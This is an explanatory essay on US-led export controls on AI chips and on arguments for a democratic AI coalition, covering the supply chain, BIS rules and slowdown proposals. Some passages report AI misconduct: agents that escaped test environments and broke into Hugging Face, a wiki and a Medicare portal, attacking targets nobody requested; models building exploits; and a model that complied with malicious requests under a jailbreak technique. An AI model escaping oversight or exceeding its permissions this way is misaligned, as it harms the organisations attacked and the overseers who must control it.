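# Whether alliances of democracies can govern dual-use AI through export controls

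## What is controlled, and by whom

An export control is a law that requires sellers to get government permission before supplying certain goods, software or knowledge to certain countries or customers, or for certain uses. Since 2018 the United States has used such controls to keep China from buying the most advanced computer chips and from learning to make them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the United States wants to keep its lead in chips and artificial intelligence (AI) and to frustrate China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which turns commercial advances to military purposes. The controls began with chips. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes how they expanded to include chipmaking machines, computing power rented over a network and, since 2026, some AI models.

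Other countries make many of the goods that the United States wants to withhold, so it has negotiated matching controls on chipmaking machines with Japan and the Netherlands. Many supporters of these controls think democracies should lead the development of advanced AI and act together to deny its key inputs to authoritarian rivals. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, argues in its announcement *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". Such a programme is difficult to carry out largely because the technology is dual-use.

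### Dual use

Under US law, an item is dual-use if it has both civilian applications and military, terrorist, law-enforcement or weapons-of-mass-destruction applications. Most goods on the control lists need further work before a buyer can turn them from peaceful to harmful use, but an AI model can need very little.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its researchers had used a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for security flaws. The model found one that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. OpenBSD is an operating system known for its security, and it runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. Anyone able to connect to a machine running it could use the flaw to crash the machine. Anthropic told the maintainers, and the flaw was patched.

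Attackers and defenders find software flaws in the same way, by reading the code. The defender then repairs the code, while the attacker writes an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. Mythos Preview could also write exploits. It chained together several flaws in the core of the Linux operating system to get from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine. Six months later, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five attack chains from an unreleased model, against Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux.

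Criminals have begun to use the same skill. Google reported in May 2026 that a criminal group had used AI to write an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a widely used administration tool. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, and the group planned to use it on a large scale. The attackers' mistakes probably spoiled the attempt, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). Defenders seem to have had the advantage for a while. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported in July that attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws found with AI, though that count can include only attacks that somebody noticed. By November, Google described groups that run several AI agents together to speed up their intrusions, and Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized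 Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reported a case in which such a system turned flaws into working attacks by itself.

The same capability lets a model help patch software or break into it. A government that wants to allow only the patching has to regulate who gets the model, what they use it for, or the hardware it runs on. Anthropic restricted who could get Mythos Preview by keeping it off the market and giving it to a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Export controls have mostly applied to the hardware, because a few countries make nearly all of it.

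### The supply chain

Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, need enormous amounts of computing power, or compute, to train and run. Compute comes from specialised chips, and one or two countries dominate almost every stage of their supply chain.

The supply chain starts with design, in which engineers lay out a chip using specialised software and licensed blocks of ready-made circuitry. The American company Nvidia leads in AI chips. Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated, exposing bottlenecks* (2025) puts the US share at 51% of all chip design and 68% of design software and licensed circuitry combined. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, using data from about 2021, puts the US share of design software alone at 96%, but Lin doubts that anyone can monopolise design for long. Software and blueprints are easier to transfer than machines, and China, Taiwan, South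 Korea and several European countries already design a meaningful share of the world's logic chips, which perform calculations.

A factory then uses lithography machines, which draw the circuit with light, to print the design onto silicon discs called wafers. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells machines that use it. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses ASML's own history to reach a starting estimate of the late 2030s for when China will produce EUV machines on a commercial scale. The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines give less control over chipmaking. Nikon of Japan also makes some of them, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC has reportedly used DUV equipment to make fairly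 advanced chips for Huawei's phones.

Besides lithography, which gets most of the attention, chipmaking requires machines that deposit thin films of material on a wafer and machines that etch material away. American firms dominate deposition. According to Lin, Applied Materials and Lam Research supply 91% of one major type of deposition tool. American and Japanese firms supply the etching tools. Japan also supplies 96% of the equipment that coats wafers with light-sensitive chemicals before lithography, and an EUV machine is of little use without that equipment.

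The Taiwanese company TSMC makes 90% of the most advanced chips, according to the research site MacroPolo, and Samsung of South Korea is the only other firm that can make them in volume. The United States has 10% of the world's wafer fabrication across all grades of chip. TSMC also does the advanced packaging that joins each AI chip to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. By the end of 2025, memory accounted for about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components.

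Finished chips go into data centres. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. American companies also build the most capable models, but the use of models is less concentrated than the hardware they run on. *Secure Line Readout* (2026), published by FDD Action, an advocacy group that favours tighter controls, puts Chinese models at about 1% of worldwide AI usage in 2025 and about 30% in 2026.

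### Where the chokepoints are

A chokepoint is a stage with so few suppliers that they can cut others off. EUV lithography is the clearest case, followed by leading-edge fabrication and HBM. Design software and deposition tools qualify on market share, though Lin cautions that software moves easily. Data centres and models do not qualify in the same way, because a country with the chips can build its own.

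A chokepoint is different from a shortage. Epoch AI finds that packaging limited the output of AI chips in late 2024 and early 2025, and that memory then became the constraint and will probably remain scarce through 2027. Such a shortage limits American buyers as well as Chinese ones, and it ends when somebody builds another factory, whereas ASML's position as a chokepoint rests on decades of accumulated work.

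Most of the strongest chokepoints lie outside the United States, in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. FDD Action acknowledges that the United States has limited direct leverage over memory and packaging. This gives it a practical reason to form a coalition, whatever the members think about democracy. China has leverage too, because it supplies rare earth magnets that American manufacturers need. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* also puts China's share of the world's capacity for older types of chip at about half. In May 2025 the US government began to require licences for sales of chip-design software to China. It dropped the requirement in July, after Beijing agreed to resume licensing magnets for American firms.

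### How a US export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the President authority over dual-use exports, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the detailed regulations. An exporter first checks the item against BIS's Commerce Control List, which has ten categories. The University of South Alabama's *Examples of dual-use items* describes these categories, which range from nuclear goods and microorganisms to electronics, computers and spacecraft. The list classifies chips by technical measures such as processing performance.

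Whether a chip needs a licence, the government's permission for a particular transaction, also depends on the destination. A licence requirement is not a ban, and whether BIS grants a licence depends largely on its review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS expects to refuse applications, whereas it weighs each one under case-by-case review. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) reports that in January 2026 BIS kept Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, on the list but moved it from presumed denial to case-by-case review for customers in China, on condition that a laboratory in the United States tests the chips first.

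The regulations also restrict exports according to the end user and end use. The Entity List names foreign organisations whose activities BIS considers contrary to American security or foreign policy. According to the law firm O'Melveny, practically any export to a listed organisation that falls under the regulations needs a licence, even for low-tech goods, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. A separate list covers military end users. BIS once let exporters sell dual-use goods to Chinese military firms without a licence if the goods were for non-military purposes. It has since withdrawn this waiver, presumably because sellers have little means of knowing how a general-purpose machine is used after delivery.

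Companies can get around lists of names by changing their own, setting up subsidiaries or buying through a firm that BIS has not listed. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* counts 143 additions to the Entity List in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones, but later suspended the rule. The Congressional Research Service noted that Changxin Memory Technologies, which leads China's effort to make its own HBM, was still unlisted in September 2025 and could buy American chipmaking equipment.

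The controls described so far cover goods that leave the United States, but most advanced chips never enter it. The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods made abroad if they are the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if the essential equipment in the plant that makes them is itself such a product. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* sets out the version for the Entity List. That version applies only if the maker also knows that a designated company is a party to the deal or that the item will go into that company's products. For example, a factory in Taiwan that uses American deposition tools to make wafers for Huawei needs a licence from Washington, even though the wafers never enter the United States.

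BIS wrote that version of the rule in 2020 with Huawei in mind. In December 2024 it expanded the rule and added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which extended it to South Korean manufacturers. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to Chinese customers that month, before the new controls effectively closed the market. The rule has force because few advanced factories can run without American tools, and it lets Washington bind an ally's companies without the ally's consent.

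"Export" has a wider meaning in these regulations than in ordinary speech. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *§ 734.13 Export* includes the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, called a "deemed export". Showing controlled manufacturing instructions to a Chinese engineer on a work visa in a California office therefore counts as an export. Permanent residents and naturalised citizens are exempt. Renting a chip over the internet transfers neither the chip nor its blueprints, and BIS did not issue a rule on such remote access to data centres in third countries until November 2026.

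### Alliances, treaties and three separate questions

Governments can form alliances over AI on the basis of values or interests. A values-based alliance cites a shared commitment to democracy and rights as its reason for cooperating, and requires that commitment for membership. It excludes China regardless of what China offers, and if it applied its rule consistently, it would also exclude a useful supplier with a repressive government. An interest-based alliance selects members for what they can contribute or obstruct, and they stay only as long as they benefit. The Netherlands matters to chip controls because ASML is based there, and it would matter just as much under a different system of government.

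A treaty open to rivals has another purpose, to bind governments that distrust one another. It needs rules they can all accept and, usually, a way to check that they comply. One example is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members include the United States, Russia and China.

Few existing arrangements are purely alliances of democracies that govern through export controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule, since rescinded, that exempted 18 countries from licensing for advanced chips. The Congressional Research Service describes them as partners in intelligence, security and semiconductors, without mentioning democracy. Pax Silica, the US-led partnership on AI supply chains, rests on a non-binding declaration. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, includes all 193 member states, but it is a discussion forum with no binding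 authority.

To ask whether alliances of democracies can govern dual-use AI through export controls is to ask three things at once:

1. Should democracies lead the development of advanced AI?
2. Do shared values hold a coalition together when its members' interests pull apart?
3. Can denying a dual-use technology to outsiders govern what the technology does?

The answers to these questions need not agree. Someone may want democracies to lead in AI and still think, as some critics do, that the controls push China to build its own industry sooner. A coalition might last for decades on commercial interest, with shared values mattering little beyond rhetoric. And controls could keep chips from China without governing what people elsewhere do with models trained on such chips. The exploit that Google found in May 2026 came from a criminal group with access to AI, and a shortage of chips in China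 would not obviously have stopped it.

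## The argument that democracies should lead AI development

The case for democratic leadership in AI began as a case for American leadership. In 2019 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed policies to "cement America's lead in AI for decades" (CNAS, 2019). Later writers turned this national aim into a plan for an alliance of democracies. Since 2024, many have expected the decisive years to come before 2030.

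### From techno-democracies to an AI coalition

In *Uniting the Techno-Democracies* (Foreign Affairs, 2020), Jared Cohen, then at Google, and Richard Fontaine, who runs CNAS, worried that authoritarian governments were setting the terms on which the world uses technology while democracies responded one by one. They proposed a "T-12", an informal forum of twelve democracies with strong technology industries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Canada, Australia, South Korea, Finland, Sweden, India and Israel. Because they picked members for their politics and general strength in technology, they left out the Netherlands and Taiwan, where ASML and TSMC, the two firms that matter most to advanced chips, are based.

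Congress set up the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence as an advisory body, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Its *Final Report* (2021) focused more on hardware. It advised the government to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips, and to get the Netherlands and Japan to refuse China the lithography tools it would need to catch up. According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American concern, which had first been about anyone misusing advanced AI, narrowed to China at about this time, and in October 2022 the United States imposed sweeping export controls.

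Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that democracies urgently needed to lead. He thought AI might match human researchers by about 2027 and then automate AI research, which would soon produce superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. He argued that a lead of one to three years could then decide a war, much as better technology decided the Gulf War of 1991. A country with a comfortable lead could also use some of it to work on safety, he argued, whereas a country only two months ahead could not. He proposed that a few close allies build superintelligence together and share its peaceful benefits with a wider group, including some non-democracies, that agreed to accept rules in return.

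Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed something similar in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which he called an "entente" strategy. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would then use AI to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it, until the holdouts preferred joining to competing.

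In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones at a low reported cost, and many commentators concluded that export controls had failed. Amodei disagreed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He wrote that costs had been falling across the industry for years and that companies spent the savings on training better models, so efficient methods make chips more valuable. He expected AI that outperforms nearly all humans at nearly everything to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that there would be two AI superpowers if China could get the chips, but that otherwise the United States and its allies might lead alone. A temporary lead might then become lasting, because AI would be helping to build better AI.

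The fullest version came in June 2026 from Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay on which Fontaine commented in draft. Amodei rejects the view of AI as a matter of trade policy, in which a country's aim is to spread its products around the world. He expects AI to be the main source of military and economic power for any nation, and wants democracies to form a global coalition around it. Members would:

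- share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries;
- coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks;
- spread the economic benefits of AI within the coalition;
- defend one another, with AI and against it;
- reject AI-powered repression at home;
- cooperate to limit job losses.

Amodei would start the coalition with democracies, which he expects to join readily, and then admit less aligned countries that agree to meet its standards. Ideally, the whole world would eventually join. Export controls would serve this values-based alliance by weakening rivals and making it less attractive to stay outside. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* called this approach Cold War logic.

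A month earlier, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) had presented the US government's choice as two scenarios. In one, the government closes the gaps in its controls, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing. Democracies write the rules for AI, and the Chinese government has reasons to cooperate. In the other, the US government does nothing more, and Chinese companies stay a few months behind by using smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). They then win much of the world market with cheap models that are good enough.

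### Five premises

Taken together, these works rest on five claims:

1. Advanced AI will give the country that leads in it great military and economic power.
2. Some country will lead, because somebody will build the technology whatever others do.
3. Democracies would use the lead better than authoritarian states would.
4. A lead buys time to make AI safe.
5. Denying chips, equipment and models to rivals preserves the lead.

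If all five claims hold, democracies should lead AI development and use export controls to stay ahead. All but one of the claims are empirical, though some of the evidence won't be available until the technology exists. The other claim, that democracies would use the lead better, combines a prediction about how they would act with a judgement about who ought to hold power.

The premises can also fail separately. If denying technology to rivals did not work, democracies could still try to lead by innovating faster, but the case for export controls would fail. If a lead gave them no extra time to work on safety, democracies could still want one because they fear Chinese repression and military power.

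### A lead in what?

In The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, predicted that AI would probably become the most powerful and strategic technology in history. Amodei later wrote that if a data centre can do the work of 100 million geniuses, a government could assign 10 million each to military strategy, making drones and weapons research, and still have 70 million left. He suggested that a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing US Marines of the Second World War. Nobody can test this until such systems exist, and the comparison depends on a wider gap than the one to two years that his own company hopes for.

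Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that democracies need strong AI to defend themselves, but objects that "lead" has no definition. A country can lead in benchmark scores, cyberattack, cyber defence, robotics, manufacturing or everyday use, and different countries can lead in different areas at the same time. A country with a better model must still find the minerals, build the factories and train the soldiers before it can field drones. For Bauschard, a lead matters only if it is in a particular capability, changes what one side can do to the other, and lasts longer than the next model release.

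The measurements available in 2026 disagree widely, which supports this objection. Anthropic puts American models at least several months ahead. Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* reports a comparison in which Anthropic's best model beat its Chinese counterpart by only 2.7% and China led in scientific publications, patents and installed industrial robots. The United States has five times as much computing power as China in the largest AI supercomputers, according to the UN panel. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says Chinese policymakers are running several AI races of their own, for efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also expects China to be strongest in applications. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had already concluded in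 *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* that no single formula shows who is winning.

Anthropic divides the AI contest with China into four fronts: the capability of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability during the transition to advanced AI. It ranks capability first because better models also help a country on the other fronts, but it concedes that China could win on adoption and cost with weaker models.

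The most persuasive evidence for this argument comes from cyberattacks. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government would have been the first to use it for hacking. This capability is specific and doesn't depend on factories. Mythos Preview also helped defenders. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A lead in models is much less certain to give a country power over others through drones and weapons production, where factories and supply chains limit what a model can add.

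### Whether someone must lead

The claim that some country will lead AI development contains two predictions. The first is that if one country stops alone, the others will continue. Bauschard accepts this, and few writers on either side dispute it. The second is that countries cannot jointly restrain themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI both infeasible and undesirable, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build it first.

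Whether countries can agree depends largely on what they offer one another. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a slowdown that keeps it permanently in second place. Salib would still have the United States use "the threat of throttling", but to encourage a mutual deal. A government that wants such a deal must be willing to relax its export controls in exchange, which a government that wants a lasting lead must refuse to do. Anthropic considers the two aims compatible because it believes talks with China go best when the United States is far ahead.

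Bauschard argues that an overwhelming American lead might make Beijing think it had little time left to act. He cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the advantage became permanent. Talk of a race may also harden attitudes in both capitals. These risks show that pursuing a lead affects the chances of a joint slowdown, though not that one is possible. Assuming that a slowdown is impossible could therefore help make it so.

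### Who would use the power better

Supporters have plenty of evidence about China. Anthropic describes how security agencies in Xinjiang combined facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring to repress ethnic minorities. It also says the Chinese military is buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Repression has always needed people to carry it out, and they sometimes refuse, but AI could remove that limit.

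The same paper reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office that tests AI models. When the Center used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. CNAS (2025) also considers China's AI safety culture more dangerous than that of the United States.

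These figures show how well a model resists misuse by its users, but little about whether a company can control its own systems. The American record on such control was poor in 2026. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, lists what OpenAI's agents did after escaping their test environments that summer. They broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, and entered a non-public Australian Medicare portal. OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations. American companies deserve some credit for disclosing such incidents, but disclosure does not show that they can control their systems.

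AI could also make a leading democracy less democratic, an objection Amodei raises himself. He fears a "surprise seizure of power", in which an automated drone army would obey unlawful orders that soldiers might refuse. He also warns that surveillance AI could infer citizens' private thoughts from data the government can already buy. He does not trust companies with such power either. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts Amodei's list of dangers, which includes mass propaganda and a global dictatorship, with his wish to help one government get ahead. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, cites a current war as an example. Shultz writes that the United States is the country that relies on AI for military dominance today, and in June Amodei said he did not know whether Claude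 had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

In reply, Amodei proposes reforming democracies while they lead. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, give courts and legislatures oversight of such weapons, stop the government from buying bulk data on its citizens, and give people facing government action access to AI as good as the government's. Coalition members would have to adopt similar safeguards. But his plan leaves each member full authority over its own affairs, and the United States, which has most of the compute, would be the hardest member to discipline. The safeguards would therefore depend on American courts, voters and Congress.

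Democracies have courts and voters that can correct a government, which is a fair reason to prefer that they lead AI development. It is a weaker reason to trust a lead that lasts for decades, because nobody knows who will govern the leading country by then.

### How a lead could buy time for safety

Anthropic argues that a large lead would give a laboratory time to stop and check its models. This is a response to the worry that a race makes developers cut corners. In its view, if American and Chinese laboratories are close together, companies will release models sooner and test them less, and governments will hesitate to regulate. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei suggested that a country two years ahead might use perhaps six months of its lead for safety work.

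*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a small mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it comes first. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Every team scores 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster. Otherwise, the winner scores 1 and the other teams score 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

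Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which then equals its expected score. If it stays behind, its expected score is *s*(1 − *e*). The follower does better by overtaking if *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. So the leader chooses the highest safety that gives the follower no reason to overtake, which is *s* = Δ/*e*, or *s* = 1 if the lead is at least as large as the enmity *e*.

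In the cases below, a lead of 0.2 is enough to cover a fifth of what full precautions cost.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety (*s*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |

Doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 at full enmity doubles the leader's safety, as Amodei and Aschenbrenner would expect. Halving the enmity instead has the same effect. If a policy doubles the lead but also doubles the enmity, from 0.5 to 1, safety stays at 0.4. Export controls might do this if they widen the gap with China but also convince Beijing that it cannot accept an American victory.

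A second difficulty for the claim, under the model, is that the rival that most limits the leader's safety level may be another American company. Suppose a leading American laboratory has a Chinese rival 0.4 behind, at enmity 1, and an American rival 0.05 behind, at enmity 0.5. The Chinese rival alone would allow the leader a safety level of 0.4, but the American rival allows only 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, so the leader must choose 0.1. Widening the lead over the Chinese laboratory would not raise that level. A national lead gives the leading laboratory more time for safety only if the companies inside the country stop racing one another, or come to care much less about which of them wins.

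Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams increase the danger, and that it grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. Their model is greatly simplified. It has one race, one winner and a known trade-off between safety and speed, whereas real companies release new systems every few months without knowing how safe they are. Precautions may also save time. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Even so, the model shows that a lead improves safety only if the leader uses the extra time for it, which the claim about safety time leaves out.

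### Denial and the size of the gap

Supporters of export controls base their argument on compute. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that compute would probably decide the competition and that China's best AI chips were falling further behind. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that chips and chipmaking tools were the most significant factor the United States can control. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

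Anthropic argues that better methods will not make up for a shortage of compute, because finding them takes experiments that need compute. It also disputes that export controls provoked China into building its own chip industry, since Beijing's "Made in China 2025" programme and national chip fund came before the controls. It adds that executives at Chinese laboratories cite the shortage of chips as a main constraint.

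After four years of export controls, the best Chinese models are still only months behind the best American ones. Anthropic blames evasion through smuggling, rented data centres abroad and distillation. In testimony to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Chan agrees that distillation is a serious problem but does not think it fully explains Chinese progress. There is a limit to how much distillation can improve a model, and American researchers recognise genuine innovations in Chinese laboratories' published work.

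Anthropic's explanation is plausible but hard to refute, because it fits both a wide gap, if the controls work, and a narrow one, if they leak. A better test is to close some of the leaks and see whether the gap grows. BIS issued its rule on remote access to data centres only in November 2026, so the results will take a while. Until then, the evidence that controls limit China's compute is stronger than the evidence that they keep its best models far behind.

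### Slowing down without losing the lead

For years, people who wanted to beat China in AI and people who wanted to slow AI down were mostly on opposite sides. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei tried to combine the two positions. He wanted to slow down partly because, since about that summer, AI had been speeding up the research that produces better AI (recursive self-improvement). His other reason was that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had behaved like a devoted collective, attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the whole internet.

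Amodei thought the pause that campaigners requested in 2023 was pointless, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models are capable enough to do so, and he now believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic immediately agreed to do. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The second step addresses the rivalry between American laboratories described in the racing model, although some of the agreement would need government help to be legal.

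Amodei argued that companies in democracies could slow down, but Shultz quotes him as saying that the slowdown had to be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes. If they slowed further, Chinese projects would pull ahead, would run the safety risks that American companies were avoiding, and might come to dominate democracies militarily. Export controls had been a way to win, and under this argument they would also determine how far the leader could slow down without falling behind. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that in the same essay he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres.

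Amodei wants a year or two, but his company estimates the present lead in models at several months. The rest of the time would have to come from tighter controls, an agreement with China, or some advantage other than the lead in models.

Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Stan quotes, criticized Amodei for trying to hold China back while accepting that cooperation with it will eventually be necessary. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models and so has a commercial interest in restricting them. Bauschard saw a contradiction between Amodei's fear that AI will escape human control and his assumption, when writing about China, that the same systems will obey whichever state owns them. The two positions are partly compatible, since Amodei thinks either outcome is possible and wants to guard against both. But an uncontrollable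 AI would be no safer if it were American, so a lead is worth less the more likely AI is to escape control.

In November, Amodei outlined legislation based on the proposal. He still wanted to coordinate with China on safety without loosening export controls, and he welcomed a new US–China hotline for reporting AI incidents. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains how the brake would work. In September, Amodei had suggested two methods: limiting the compute that companies use to make models more capable, or blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards. He now preferred thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. A government agency could stop even a training run inside the company. Anthropic had also adopted a first version of a separate limit on how quickly AI can be used to build the next AI, under which it waits 14 days before using a new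 frontier model to improve later ones.

A safety threshold can conflict with limiting a slowdown to the length of the US lead. If an agency blocks a model whose missing safeguards will take a year to develop, and China is six months behind, the agency must either release a model it considers unsafe or let China draw ahead. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's answer, which is that the United States has other ways to restrain China, must balance concern about China against the need for safety, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also asked Congress for three bills to tighten controls, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts. Much of his answer depends on how far ahead the United States really is.

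### The nine-to-one estimate

Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought in October 2026, argues that the United States has room to slow down because its real advantage is in compute. Parrack estimates that it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Parrack calls this slowdown "pacing", which means running AI research below full speed, for example by capping the compute that laboratories spend on it, while people keep using existing models.

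The first part of the argument is about research speed. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, so it can run more experiments and more AI researchers at once. But experiments often have to wait for one another's results, and Parrack estimates that the American laboratory would be only about 1.9 times as fast, close to the square root of 3.5, if both sides had equally capable AI. It could therefore match China's pace with a fraction of its compute and use the rest for safety and security, or set aside less and keep some of its lead in speed.

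The second part of the argument is that the United States could run about nine times as many AI models as China, in the economy or in defence, even if the two countries' models were equally good. If China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9, and each uses 0.5 for research, China has 0.5 left for everything else and the United States has 8.5, which is 17 times as much. With that much compute, the United States could run several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker.

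Parrack adds that a lead in models is of little use while others can steal it. If China can copy an American model's weights or its developer's methods, the United States can lose months of advantage overnight. The laboratories are not on track to be able to stop a determined state without help, and slower AI development would give them time to improve their security.

The nine-to-one figure is higher than the five to one implied by the UN panel's figures. Anthropic cites an estimate of about eleven to one if the United States tightens its controls. The argument could still hold at five to one, but by a smaller margin.

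Parrack considers three ways in which it might fail. In one, the United States loses its lead by accident. Its compute should then help it recover, since a laboratory that was three months behind but worked 1.9 times as fast would catch up in a little over three months. But the figure of 1.9 applies only if both sides have equally good AI. When AI does much of the research, the side with the worse AI works more slowly and so takes longer to catch up.

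China might also pool its compute without the United States doing the same. The 3.5-fold advantage compares one laboratory with another. If the leading Chinese laboratory had a third of China's AI compute, a national project that combined all of it would cut the advantage to about 1.2-fold. American companies could pool theirs in response, but only with the government's support.

The remaining possibility is that the United States slows down and the export controls then fail. A lead in compute is more durable than a lead in models, because data centres take longer to copy, but China can buy, smuggle or rent compute. Anthropic notes that Chinese companies already train leading models on American chips in Southeast Asia, so counting only the chips inside China would overstate the American advantage. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* tests the effects of looser and stricter controls. Parrack's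 reassurance depends on stricter controls that allies also enforce.

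## How appeals to values and security shape US–China competition

The stricter controls that Parrack relies on will last only as long as the US government supports them. Since 2022 it has changed which chips China may buy several times, citing national security both when it banned sales and when it allowed them.

### Securitisation

Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat so serious that it justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the idea in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, a speaker with some authority tells an audience that something it values, such as the survival of the state, is in danger. If the audience accepts this, the speaker can act outside the ordinary rules. The theory applies whether or not the threat is real. Applying it involves asking who is speaking, to whom, and what measure follows.

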